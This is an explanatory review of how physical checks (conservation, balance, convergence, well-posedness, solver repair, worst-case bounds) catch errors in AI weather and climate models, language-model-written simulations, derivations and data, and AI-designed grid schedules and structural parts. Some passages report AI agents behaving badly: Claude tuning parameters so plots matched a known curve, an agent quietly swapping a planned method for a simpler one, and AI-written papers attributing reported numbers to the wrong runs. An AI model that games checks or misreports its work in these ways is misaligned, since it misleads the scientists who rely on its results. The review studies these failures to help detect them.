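A forecast can have the right totals and still combine wind, pressure and temperature in impossible ways. Away from the equator, pressure differences and the Earth's rotation roughly determine large-scale winds, a relationship called geostrophic balance. A deep low-pressure area without strong winds circling it violates this balance. By day ten, the mismatch between wind and pressure exceeded that in ERA5 by 28.8 m/s in FuXi, another learned model, and by about 2 m/s in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

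Sometimes the fault shows up only in the wind implied by the pressure. *FastNet* (2025) calculated this wind from forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which hit Cornwall in November 2023. For a baseline version of the model, the calculated wind had honeycomb patterns that no real storm has. Small ripples in a pressure map are easy to overlook, but they stand out in the wind because it is calculated from differences between neighbouring points.

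Hydrostatic balance links temperature to height. Warm air is less dense, so the layer between two pressure levels is thicker when it is warm. If the air between 850 and 500 hectopascals (hPa) averages 270 kelvin, that layer should be about 4,190 metres thick. If a model puts the two levels only 4,150 metres apart, the residual is 40 metres. The table compares this residual with the fine detail in the wind, measured as the wavelength below which a forecast has less than half of ERA5's wind energy.

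| Model | Finest detail, 12 hours | Finest detail, 10 days | Hydrostatic residual relative to ERA5, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 km | 112 km | −0.2 m |
| NeuralGCM | 315 km | 315 km | −1.2 m |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 km | 505 km | −1.3 m |
| GraphCast | 320 km | 1,127 km | −2.0 m |
| FuXi | 334 km | 3,128 km | −3.4 m |

Ranking models by lowest hydrostatic residual would put FuXi first, although its wind and pressure match worst. FuXi's residual is approximate because its humidity data were missing. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the low residuals to smoothing. Training typically penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm should be and once where the model put it. A model can reduce its average error by blurring the storm across several possible positions, and blurred fields have fewer sharp departures from balance.

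*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) supports this explanation. GraphCast and another learned model, Aurora, were slightly closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5 at most heights. Most of the difference disappeared when they were compared with an equally smooth version of ERA5.

Newer models that generate many possible forecasts avoid much of the blurring. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested three purely learned ones: GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3. Each had a realistic amount of wind energy at each scale but did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. Checking only the amount of energy at each scale would miss this error. All the forecasts started on one day in June 2021, so the result may not apply to other weather.

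### Running a weather model for years

Small faults can grow as a model keeps running. In *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran FourCastNet 3 five times from each of four dates in 2021. All 20 runs eventually produced infinite or undefined values, 18 of them within a year.

The hydrostatic residual gave early warning of failure. In ERA5, its global average is between about 8 and 15 metres because the calculation uses only 13 pressure levels. The alarm threshold was 16 metres, and every run crossed it at least 58 days before failing, with a median of 66 days. At that point, the global surface temperature in a typical run was still within 0.1 °C of ERA5's, but about a month later it was more than 10 °C off.

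The imbalance was greatest in the tropics between 50 and 100 hPa, high in the atmosphere. The test Kasteleyn's team used, on the layer between 500 and 850 hPa, would not have covered that region. In half of the runs, the alarm also later stopped for a while because the residual fell below the threshold.

All 20 runs eventually failed, so they can't show how often the alarm would go off in a run that survived. The team also found hydrostatic imbalance in five other models. One of them, Aurora, stays stable for two years without correction but becomes too cold. Imbalance therefore seems to warn of problems, though not always of a crash.

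AI models built for climate, known as emulators, are much more stable than AI weather models. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) investigates whether this is because they use coarser grids and longer time steps. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports 1,000-year runs in which the average amount of water in the atmosphere changed by less than 0.2%. These runs repeated the same yearly cycle of external conditions, so they test stability, not whether the emulator responds correctly to a changing climate. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) reports that another emulator, DLESyM, also ran for 1,000 years with almost no global drift.

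*Samudra 2* (2026), which describes an ocean emulator, warns that a model can be accurate over a few steps but still drift and lose natural variability in long runs.

A stable simulated climate can also be wrong in ways that no global budget would detect. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that three versions of ACE2, an earlier emulator, largely reproduced the temperature extremes in their training data. But the correlation between summer land temperatures and those of earlier days faded too quickly, falling below 0.1 within 8 days, compared with 11 days in ERA5. All the AI models in the study also lost most of the effect of past rainfall, which the soil stores as moisture. A researcher using them to study how dry soil prolongs a heatwave could get the wrong answer.

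### What does a violation tell a forecaster?

Models without explicit physics can forecast very well. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's hurricane model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026). Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day cyclone forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The budget tests above covered GraphCast, an older Google DeepMind model, so they do not show how well the hurricane model conserves mass or energy.

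Some departures from physics may even help AI weather models. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly and eventually change the weather everywhere (the butterfly effect). Many AI models don't reproduce the rapid early growth. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace both this fault and the models' accuracy to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large-scale weather without the errors that the motions would amplify.

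Their evidence includes results from four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew more as they do in the real effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. It also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives errors more chances to build up. But the team saw the same trade-off in a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere, where they could also control how many of the small-scale variables the AI saw.

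Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to predict past weather from present weather. This should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing erase small differences, and running those processes backwards makes tiny errors grow rapidly. Yet the model gave useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The researchers argue that this only appears to break the second law of thermodynamics, because the smoothed atmosphere that the model learned is easier to reverse than the real one.

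A violation can therefore show which uses are risky, though it doesn't show that tomorrow's forecast is wrong. A hurricane's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which a smooth model can predict well. Its strength depends on steep changes in pressure and wind near the centre. According to Lowry, the European weather centre's AI model vastly underestimated hurricane strength in the 2025 season and did worse than a forecast based on past averages. Google DeepMind's model roughly matched the official strength forecasts in 2026.

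Small violations also matter more in longer forecasts. GraphCast's extra 0.185% of water per day is small over a weekend, but at the same rate it would add about two-thirds to the atmosphere's water in a year. Removing violations doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) forced the budgets in a version of FuXi to close, and the model's forecasts improved, most of all at longer range.

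## Can automatic review catch wrong simulations, derivations and data from language models?

Language models write simulation code, rather than imitating simulations as the surrogates in the previous section do. They also derive formulas and report results, so a reviewer has to check the code, the algebra and the numbers.

Suppose a cup of coffee is 60 °C warmer than the room and cools so that its excess temperature T obeys dT/dt = −T, with time in hours. A language model writes a program that takes one-hour steps and bases the heat loss on the temperature at the end of each step, so each step halves T. After an hour, the program calculates an excess temperature of 30 °C, but the correct answer is 60/e, or 22.1 °C.

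The code runs without errors, its units are right, and its cooling curve is smooth. It also conserves energy, because the room gains exactly as much heat as the coffee loses.

### Convergence, stability and well-posedness

Running the program again with shorter steps exposes the mistake.

| Steps per hour | Excess after one hour | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 °C | 7.9 °C |
| 2 | 26.7 °C | 4.6 °C |
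| 4 | 24.6 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 8 | 23.4 °C | 1.3 °C |

The answer keeps changing, so the first one was not reliable. The error also roughly halves each time, as theory predicts for this method. This pattern, called convergence under refinement, shows that the program is solving the equation in the code, which may not be the right one. If the model had written dT/dt = −0.5T, the results would converge in the same way, to 36.4 °C.

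A program can also be numerically unstable, meaning its errors grow at every step. If the coffee program used the temperature at the start of each step, it would multiply the excess temperature T by 1 minus the step length in hours. With three-hour steps, the excess would go from 60 to −120 to 240 °C. For waves and flows, the usual safeguard is the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition, which limits the step length. Many simple methods update each grid cell from its immediate neighbours, so nothing should travel more than about one cell per step. Sound moves through air at about 340 metres per second, so a grid of one-metre cells needs steps of at most about 0.003 seconds. Longer steps usually produce wild numbers that a user will notice, unlike the earlier coffee error.

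Some problems have no reliable answer, however good the program is. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, the solution is unique, and a small change in the inputs changes it only slightly. Asking how the coffee cools without giving its starting temperature fails the second condition. Working out its past temperature can fail the third, because two cups that differ by 0.01 °C now would have differed by 220 °C ten hours ago.

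Programmers can also test a solver on a problem whose answer they have chosen in advance. Fung (2026), in *A Reproducible Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks*, applied this method to code that an AI system wrote from a single prompt. Substituting the chosen answer u = sin(πx)·sin(πy) into the equation −∇²u = f gives f = 2π²·sin(πx)·sin(πy). The solver receives f and the values of u at the boundary, and must recover u everywhere else. Halving the grid spacing cut its error to a quarter, as expected for this type of solver. Solvers for heat flow and a quantum oscillator passed similar tests against exact solutions. These are textbook problems, so the results are little evidence of how reliable AI-written solvers are on new ones.

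### The Judge Agent's five gates and audit

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* describes a system that runs such tests automatically. A language model first turns a scientist's request into a specification, which lists the region, the equations, the boundary and starting conditions, the quantities wanted and the acceptable error. The Judge applies five checks to the specification. If it fails one, it goes back for redesign, up to three times. If it passes, another agent writes and runs the solver, and the Judge audits the result.

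Twelve outside scientists supplied 72 problems they had already solved in their own research. The table shows how many the system solved when the developer removed one check at a time.

| Check removed | What it tests | Problems solved, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 64 |
| Units gate | Whether the dimensions match | 60 |
| Conditions gate | Whether boundary and starting conditions are complete and compatible | 56 |
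| Well-posedness gate | Well-posedness and numerical stability | 50 |
| Classification gate | Whether the specification identifies the right type of problem | 62 |
| Cost gate | Whether the necessary computation is affordable | 64 |
| Audit after the run | Conservation, symmetry, physical limits and residuals | 64 |
| All of them | | 38 |

The well-posedness gate made the most difference. The losses from removing each gate separately add up to 28, close to the 26 lost by removing everything at once, so the gates seem to catch mostly different errors. Removing the audit did not change the total, but six more solutions that met the error tolerance despite having unphysical features then passed without a warning.

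The system solved 89% of the outside problems with the Judge and 53% without it. The gap was widest on the 24 hardest problems, where it solved 19 with the Judge and 7 without. Only one of the eight failures with the Judge was a wrong answer. In the others, the Judge correctly rejected three problems as ill-posed and rejected two more as ambiguous, and two runs needed too much memory. The audit flagged six of the 64 successful solutions. Five flags were resolved after consultation, and the sixth remained a false alarm.

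The study's main result concerns silent failures, which are wrong answers given without a warning. It covers 134 problems: the 72 outside problems, 12 that the developer had used to design the Judge, and 50 adversarial ones meant to defeat it.

| Checks in use | Silent failures | Share of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 42% |
| Five gates | 8 | 6% |
| Five gates and audit | 2 | 1.5% |

The gates caught 48 failures before any code ran. In a simulation of burning methane, for example, some reactions were about ten billion times faster than others, and the Judge rejected a simple stepping method that would have been unstable. The audit caught six of the remaining eight. In the adversarial tests, it detected errors such as negative chemical concentrations and a shock wave that broke the rule that entropy can't decrease.

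A medical imaging test shows why physical limits are useful in an audit. Without the Judge, the generated code assumed that an X-ray scanner had turned through 360° when it had turned through 180°. The resulting image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, which are impossible because no material can absorb a negative amount of X-rays.

### Why the last two failures passed

Both remaining failures were at bifurcations, where a small change in conditions changes the number of possible solutions. One involved buckling. A ruler pressed lightly at both ends stays straight. Above a certain force it bends to one side, but the straight shape still satisfies the equations. The other involved a fluid flow near the speed at which a new flow pattern becomes possible.

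A simple equation for the sideways bend x of a compressed ruler is rx − x³ = 0, where r measures how far the force is above the critical value. When r is negative, the only solution is x = 0. When r is 0.04, there are three solutions: 0, 0.2 and −0.2. All three have a residual of exactly zero, so a residual check can't determine which one describes the real ruler.

A stability test rules out the straight ruler but neither of the bent ones. If the bend x changes at the rate rx − x³, a tiny bend near x = 0 grows, while one near 0.2 or −0.2 returns to that value. Which way the ruler bends depends on small flaws in the ruler or in the push, which the specification doesn't include.

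Error bounds also fail near a bifurcation. The bent solution, x = √r, changes with r at the rate 1/(2√r). This rate grows without limit as r approaches zero, so even a tiny uncertainty in the force makes the bound too wide to be useful.

The study proposes three ways to flag such cases, but the developer has not implemented any of them. The first changes the parameters by 5% and checks whether the answer changes by more than half. This could miss the ruler case, because a solver that has found x = 0 may find it again. The second checks whether small disturbances grow, which would flag the straight ruler. The third repeats the simulation from five slightly different starting points.

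### How strong is the evidence?

The study's only author is the sole founder of the company that develops the Judge. To limit this conflict of interest, an independent coordinator collected the outside problems before the system ran any of them, and the scientists who submitted the problems judged the answers. Three outside researchers also reproduced the results on the 12 development problems. But the Judge was designed around those 12, so these results don't show how well it works on new problems.

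The paper also contradicts itself. The planning model wrote incorrect equations for 4 of 20 vague or incomplete requests. One passage says the Judge caught all four, but later ones give a catch rate of 75%. The 75% may reflect that three were corrected by redesign and one needed a human, but the paper does not say so. The text counts two failures that the audit missed, while the supplementary list of adversarial tests shows three. Two sections also disagree about which language model was used.

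The 89% success rate on outside problems is therefore better evidence than the 1.5% silent failure rate. Only ten of the adversarial tests were designed to produce answers that meet the error tolerance but are qualitatively wrong. Even if the count of two is correct, two failures in 134 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The large improvement over no checking is still convincing because it also appears on the outside problems.

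Even a correct specification helps only if the agent follows it. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, gave AI agents four machine-learning research projects, and three failed. In one, training hit time limits after only 1% of its planned steps, so the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one. If an agent simplified a physics problem in the same way, its solver could still pass every convergence test, so a reviewer also has to compare the finished code with the specification.

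### Checking a derivation

A derivation often has no numerical output to check, so physicists test the formula itself. They see whether it reduces to a known result in a special case and whether it has the right symmetries. For example, reversing a particle's direction should not change its kinetic energy. They can also calculate the same quantity by a different method.

Suppose a language model has to derive the kinetic energy of a particle moving close to the speed of light, c. The correct formula is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At everyday speeds, it should reduce to ½mv². The table compares the correct formula with two wrong ones.

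| Formula | Energy at low speed | Energy at 0.8c |
|---|---|---|
| 2(γ − 1)mc² | mv² | 1.33 mc² |
| ½γmv² | ½mv² | 0.53 mc² |
| (γ − 1)mc² | ½mv² | 0.67 mc² |

All three formulas for the particle's kinetic energy have the right units, give the same energy whether the particle moves forward or backward, and grow without limit as it approaches the speed of light. The low-speed limit rules out the first formula, which has a wrong factor that a unit check can't detect. The second formula is also wrong, but it passes all of these tests. A program can reject it by adding up the work a force does in accelerating the particle from rest to 0.8c. The total is 0.67 mc², which doesn't match the formula's value.

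Physicists used a known limit and a recalculation to confirm a formula that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed in 2026. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues studied gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. They wanted the amplitude of a certain process, which determines how likely the process is, and had worked it out by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their long expressions, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula.

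The team confirmed that the formula satisfies a standard recursion, which builds the amplitude for many gluons from those for fewer. They also checked that the formula behaves as a known theorem requires when the energy of one gluon approaches zero. The recursion is the stronger test because it covers every number of gluons, while many wrong formulas could behave correctly in that limit. Two members of the team work for OpenAI, but other physicists can repeat the checks.

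An AI agent can also make a wrong calculation appear to pass. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a calculation about particle collisions. He found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots match instead of looking for the errors, and had taken a key formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Agreement with a known curve is good evidence only if the calculation was not tuned to produce it. Schwartz knew the subject well enough to notice, and the final calculation depended on his corrections. A later section covers agents that mislead automatic checkers.

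### When invented measurements fit too well

Language models can also generate numbers that look like measurements. Individual values may look realistic even if the data as a whole have the wrong statistics. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich warn of this problem in simulated particle detector signals in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026).

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, tested this with a short circuit. They asked GPT-5.2 to write scripts that generate ten minutes of electrical measurements, first from a basic description and then from the full experimental procedure. They compared the output with real measurements. These are the averages for a 2.5-volt supply.

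| Source | Voltage | Current | Power | Ohm's law residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 2.50 V | 50.0 A | 125 W | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ Ω |
| Full procedure | 0.05 V | 4.9 A | About 0.3 W | Almost zero |
| Experiment | 0.91 V | 8.5 A | 7.7 W | 0.006 Ω |

Under Ohm's law, resistance equals voltage divided by current. The invented data satisfy this almost perfectly, while the real data deviate from it by a few thousandths of an ohm. A check that ranked datasets only by smallest residuals would put the invented data first. All three datasets also pass the power check, which compares voltage times current with two equivalent formulas.

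A perfect fit between voltage, current and resistance is suspicious only if the resistance was measured separately. If someone calculates resistance by dividing each voltage by the matching current, the three columns will agree exactly, however noisy the readings are. The researchers argue that the perfect fit shows the data were invented, because real voltage and current readings have independent noise, but that noise doesn't rule out a calculated resistance. The residual in the real data probably comes from rounding or from how the values were averaged.

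An energy balance that includes the power supply works better. The first script was supposed to limit the current to the supply voltage divided by the supply's internal resistance. With the script's values, that limit is 5 amperes, but the current in its data averages 50 amperes. The current sensor in the real experiment is rated for only 20 amperes.

The noise also distinguishes the invented data from the real data. Successive voltage readings had a correlation of 0.47 in the real experiment, but only 0.05 in the data from the basic description. In the data from the full procedure, current tended to fall when voltage rose, the opposite of what happens in a resistor.

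Kimuya and colleagues tested one older model on one circuit, which is too little to support their general conclusion that language models can't produce valid data for situations beyond their training. Their most demanding test, a modified version of Ohm's law, also fit the real voltages slightly worse than a constant average would have, so a strict reviewer who relied on it would have rejected the real experiment too.

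### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number in an AI-written paper can come from a real calculation and still be wrong. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 papers that nine AI agents wrote about open problems in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge had already failed 114 of them on research integrity. The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and the code. For instance, one paper's equations included a term that the final simulation never used.

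The researchers searched the agent's files for a sample of 211 reported results and found that 158 came from the source the paper described. Of the other 53, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 were missing. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the older method that the new one was meant to improve on. A physical consistency check would pass the number because it lies between 0 and 1, as a fidelity must, and has the right units. The check would also miss the error in another paper, which reported a standard deviation as an average error.

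Simply searching the files for the reported number also fails, because the number is often there even when the files don't support the result. In the two parts of the sample, such a search accepted an estimated 87% and 95% of unsupported results. The researchers therefore wrote a checker that finds every value in the files that rounds to the reported number, then compares each value's label with the words around the number in the paper. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the checker accepted it because a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the checker did not accept it because the best match was a setting.

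The checker also repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any of them matches the context as well as the reported number does, the checker does not accept the match because it could be a coincidence.

The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the best-matching values and asked it to judge each result.

| Method | Supported results accepted, out of 158 | Unsupported results accepted, out of 53 |
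|---|---|---|
| Search for the number | 158 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |
| Context checker | 78 | 7 |

The context checker has the fewest false acceptances, but it fails to confirm about half of the supported results. Most of the results it could not confirm were supported, so a user should send them to a person instead of treating them as false. The two methods work well together. Of 129 results not used to tune any method, 52 passed both, and 51 of those were supported.

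The labels came from members of the research team, although two of them independently agreed on 45 of the 48 results they both checked. The method also needs access to the agent's files, which readers of a published paper often don't have. Confirming a number shows only that the paper reports the calculation faithfully. If an agent ran the coffee program with one-hour steps and reported an excess of 30 °C, the checker could trace that number to the correct file and line even though it is 8 °C too high.

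## Do physical checks make AI-designed structures and power schedules safe to use?

Power grids and load-bearing parts are well suited to physical checks because engineers know the governing equations and have conventional solvers that can test an AI's proposal and often repair it. But a proposal that passes these tests can still be unsafe if the solver leaves out something important, such as a sideways load or a broken power line.

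### How a balanced schedule can overload a line

Grid operators decide how much each power station should generate. Finding the cheapest schedule that the grid can carry is called optimal power flow. A conventional solver can take several seconds on a large grid, so developers train neural networks to predict the answer in milliseconds.

Generation has to equal the load plus the losses in the lines. This schedule generates slightly too much:

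| | Power |
|---|---|
| Generation | 103 MW |
| Load | 100 MW |
| Losses | 2 MW |
| Mismatch | +1 MW |

The power-flow equations require the power entering and leaving every bus, a junction where lines, generators or customers connect, to balance. The flow along a line depends on the voltages at its two ends, so the operator can't simply choose which route the power takes. Lines also carry reactive power, which moves back and forth without delivering net energy but still uses capacity. A line carrying 80 units of ordinary power and 60 of reactive power uses √(80² + 60²) = 100 units of its capacity.

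A power-flow program calculates voltages and flows from the proposed generator settings, and adjusts one generator's output to cover any mismatch between supply and demand. The schedule then balances, but it can still break the limits on generators, voltages and lines.

The cheapest power schedule often runs a line exactly at its limit, so even a tiny prediction error can overload it. Suppose a town needs 150 MW. A cheap power station can send it up to 100 MW along a single line, and an expensive local one supplies the other 50 MW. If a neural network predicts 103 and 47 MW instead, the total is right, but the line is overloaded by 3%. The schedule also costs less than the true optimum, because it uses more cheap power than the line can carry.

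*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on standard test grids. The table shows results for a grid with 118 buses. The overload figure is the largest line overload in each test case, averaged across all cases. The heavy-load test also changed some of the grid's operating limits.

| Method | Average error in generation, normal load | Worst-line overload, normal load | Worst-line overload, heavy load | Time, normal load |
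|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.3% | 0.5% | 124% | 11 ms |
| Network trained with penalties for violations | 1.1% | 0.5% | 257% | 11 ms |
| Penalty-trained network, then solver repair | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 564 ms |

A line overloaded by 124% carries more than twice its rated power. The plain network's heavy-load schedules cost about 26% less than the correct ones, but only because they broke the limits. The penalties didn't help under heavy load, probably because the network had been trained with them on different loads and limits.

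### What solver repair costs

The repair method checks each predicted schedule and calls a solver if the schedule breaks a limit. In Liu and colleagues' normal-load tests, every schedule needed repair. On the 118-bus grid, repair took longer than the 433 milliseconds a conventional solver needed to find a schedule from scratch, so the neural network saved no time.

Repair was more useful on a 300-bus grid, where it took 1.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for the conventional solver. However, it failed in 10.8% of cases, even though the researchers had kept only cases with a valid solution. An operator would need a backup method for the cases where repair fails.

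A simplified version of the power-scheduling problem ignores losses and reactive power and treats all voltages as equal. Projecting schedules onto this version's limits removed every violation on the 300-bus grid in 11 milliseconds, while a conventional solver took 3.3 seconds. The resulting schedules satisfy only the simplified equations, so they could still overload a line in the full model.

### Proving a worst case

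Tests on sample cases can miss rare but severe violations. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) tested one neural network on 5,000 cases from a 300-bus grid. The neural network's line violations averaged 0.002 in standardised units, but the worst was 1.20.

The team therefore calculated upper bounds on the violations for every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. Suppose a network predicts a line's flow as 2x − y, where the loads x and y are each between 0.6 and 1. The predicted flow can't exceed 2 × 1 − 0.6 = 1.4, so it stays below a limit of 1.5 for all loads in that range, including those nobody has tested. A real neural network has curves and bends, which the verification program encloses between straight lines. This keeps the bound valid but can make it much larger than any violation that could occur.

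Giraud and colleagues also added the bound to the training penalty. The table shows voltage violations for a network that predicts all the voltages on a 793-bus grid. A voltage of 1 is normal.

| | Ordinary training | Training with worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest violation in 5,000 tests | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proven upper bound | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The new training made the bound about 150 times smaller, but the largest violation found in testing rose. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the network easier to verify rather than making its predictions safer. The researchers acknowledge that 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use.

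On a 57-bus grid, they reduced the bound on line violations to zero. This proves that the flows calculated from the network's predicted voltages never exceed the limits for any loads within the tested range. But the power those voltages imply for each customer connection differed from the real load by an average of 1.6% on the 57-bus grid and about 15% on the 793-bus grid. The flows on the real grid could therefore differ from the ones in the proof. The proof also assumes that every line is working, while operators usually plan for the loss of any one line.

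### Where to put the material

In topology optimisation, a program calculates where to put material so that a part is as stiff as possible for its weight. The designer specifies the available space, the loads, the supports and the amount of material. The program divides the space into small cells and works out how the part deforms by solving the balance of forces across all the cells, a method called finite element analysis. It then moves material to where it adds the most stiffness and repeats the process, often more than a hundred times.

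The usual aim is to minimise compliance, the force multiplied by the distance it moves the part. If the same load moves one bracket by 1 mm and another by 2 mm, the second has twice the compliance and half the stiffness.

AI models can generate a part in about a second, but some designs contain floating material. *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025) distinguishes isolated islands from pieces with weak or broken connections. A program can find islands by starting at a support and marking every solid cell it can reach, but weak connections are harder to detect. A worse fault is a missing load path, where no continuous material connects the load to the supports.

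Removing floating material does not necessarily make a part stiff enough. In *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026), a correction cut the floating-material error from 6.6% to 0.8% but did not change the share of parts whose compliance was more than 30% off. The paper attributes the remaining errors mainly to the parts' overall layout.

In *OAT3D*, Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a model trained on about 500,000 optimised 3D parts. They counted a design as a failure if it had more than twice the compliance of a conventionally optimised part, used far too much material, or could not be analysed by the solver. Of 2,000 designs, 42.4% failed. More than 90% of the failures had an intact load path but were too flexible, so a connectivity check would have passed them.

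Complicated loads made failure more likely. The failure rate rose from 21.4% for parts with one loaded region to 64.7% for parts with seven or more.

A few steps of conventional optimisation repaired most of the failures. The times below include calculating the stiffness.

| Method | Failed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One AI design | 42.4% | 2.9 s |
| Better of two AI designs | 34.8% | 5.8 s |
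| Better of two, then 5 conventional steps | 18.4% | 10.9 s |
| Better of two, then 10 steps | 6.5% | 15.0 s |
| Better of two, then 15 steps | 3.4% | 19.2 s |
| Full conventional optimisation | Used as the reference | 54.9 s |

Generating more designs helped less. Even the best of 32 failed for 19.9% of the problems.

Short repairs also work in two dimensions. In *Optimize Any Topology* (2025), ten steps of conventional optimization reduced the failure rate from 39% to 16%. One failed part looks almost identical to a good one, but the model put material slightly out of place at a support.

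A part that passes the compliance test may still not be strong enough, because the test measures how much the whole part deforms under its load, not whether the stress at any one point is high enough to crack it.

### Language models as designers

Language models can also design things by writing code or using engineering software. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks in nine fields that are scored mostly by running simulations or other tests. The best model at the time, o3, passed 34.4%. On a subset of the tasks, its pass rate reached almost 60% after ten rounds of feedback.

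Guo and colleagues also classified the errors of three models. Broken design constraints and missing engineering knowledge together made up roughly 55–67%, and arithmetic mistakes at most 9%. However, the structural tasks are fairly simple. *VFEAgent* (2026) notes that they are limited to idealised two-dimensional shapes such as trusses and beams.

Newer models are much better at following the rules, but they still often miss the performance targets. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) set 26 tasks, mostly involving devices that control light on a chip. In 16 of them, the AI had to create its own design. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for all 16, but only two came within 5% of every performance target. Across all 26 tasks, the highest pass rate was 19.2%, shared by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5.

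Some of the targets may be extremely hard to reach. Momeni and colleagues required the experts' reference designs for the 16 open-ended tasks to be valid, but they do not say that those designs met every target.

Across all the models, about 40% of the final designs for these tasks were invalid. GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Wonder most often broke geometry rules. For Kimi and Muse Wonder, electrical rules were the next most often broken. Gemini 4 Argon most often broke physical limits. In one task, Gemini calibrated a heater as if it were isolated, although heat from all 30 heating zones affected the device.

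Simulation feedback can greatly improve a model's results. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 builds simulations of engineering systems. Without access to the simulator, its average score fell from 78 to 8. The test used ten tasks on which the model had done well, so the drop may be smaller on other tasks.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes agents that read simulation results as text and propose new dimensions. With this feedback, the agents can work on complex parts. One test problem is a stent, a tube that holds a blood vessel open, and each simulation of it takes about two hours.

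AI models are still weak at manufacturing tasks. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested models in professional engineering software, and the top score was 45.1 for computer-aided design but 12.5 for computer-aided manufacturing.

### What the specification leaves out

Suppose an AI designs a solid steel post that is 1 metre tall, 40 mm square and fixed at the base. It must hold a load of 20 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of two tonnes. The stress is 20,000 newtons divided by 1,600 square millimetres, or 12.5 N/mm². A common structural steel begins to bend permanently at about 250 N/mm², so the post easily passes a strength check. It is also thick enough not to buckle.

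If something also pushes the top sideways, the extra stress at the base of a square post is 6FL/w³, where F is the sideways force, L is the height and w is the width.

| Sideways force | Width of the post | Highest stress | Result for steel with a limit of 250 N/mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 mm | 12.5 N/mm² | Passes |
| 2.5 kN | 40 mm | 247 N/mm² | Just passes |
| 2.5 kN | 38 mm | 287 N/mm² | Fails |
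| 3.0 kN | 40 mm | 294 N/mm² | Fails |

If the specification doesn't mention a sideways force, nothing requires the program to test for one. Even if the specification includes the 2.5 kN force, a post will fail if it is made 2 mm too narrow, or if it is full-width but made from a weak batch of steel with a limit of 230 N/mm². Engineers normally add a safety margin for such variations, but an AI will do so only if the specification or the checker requires it.

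Topology optimisation can make this problem worse because it removes material that isn't needed to carry the specified loads. Some of that material might have helped the part survive a different load.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verifying a simulation, which means checking that the program solved the equations correctly, and validating it, which means checking that they were the right equations for the real object. The trade magazine Machine Design describes validation as comparing a computer model with empirical data. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set out common terms in *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). Its guidance for structures, *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), is still current.

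Repeating a calculation with smaller steps, as in the earlier coffee example, is verification. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 2 Verification* (2025) describes this method for estimating numerical error. For the steel post, a finer grid would give a more accurate stress for the vertical load but would not reveal the missing sideways force.

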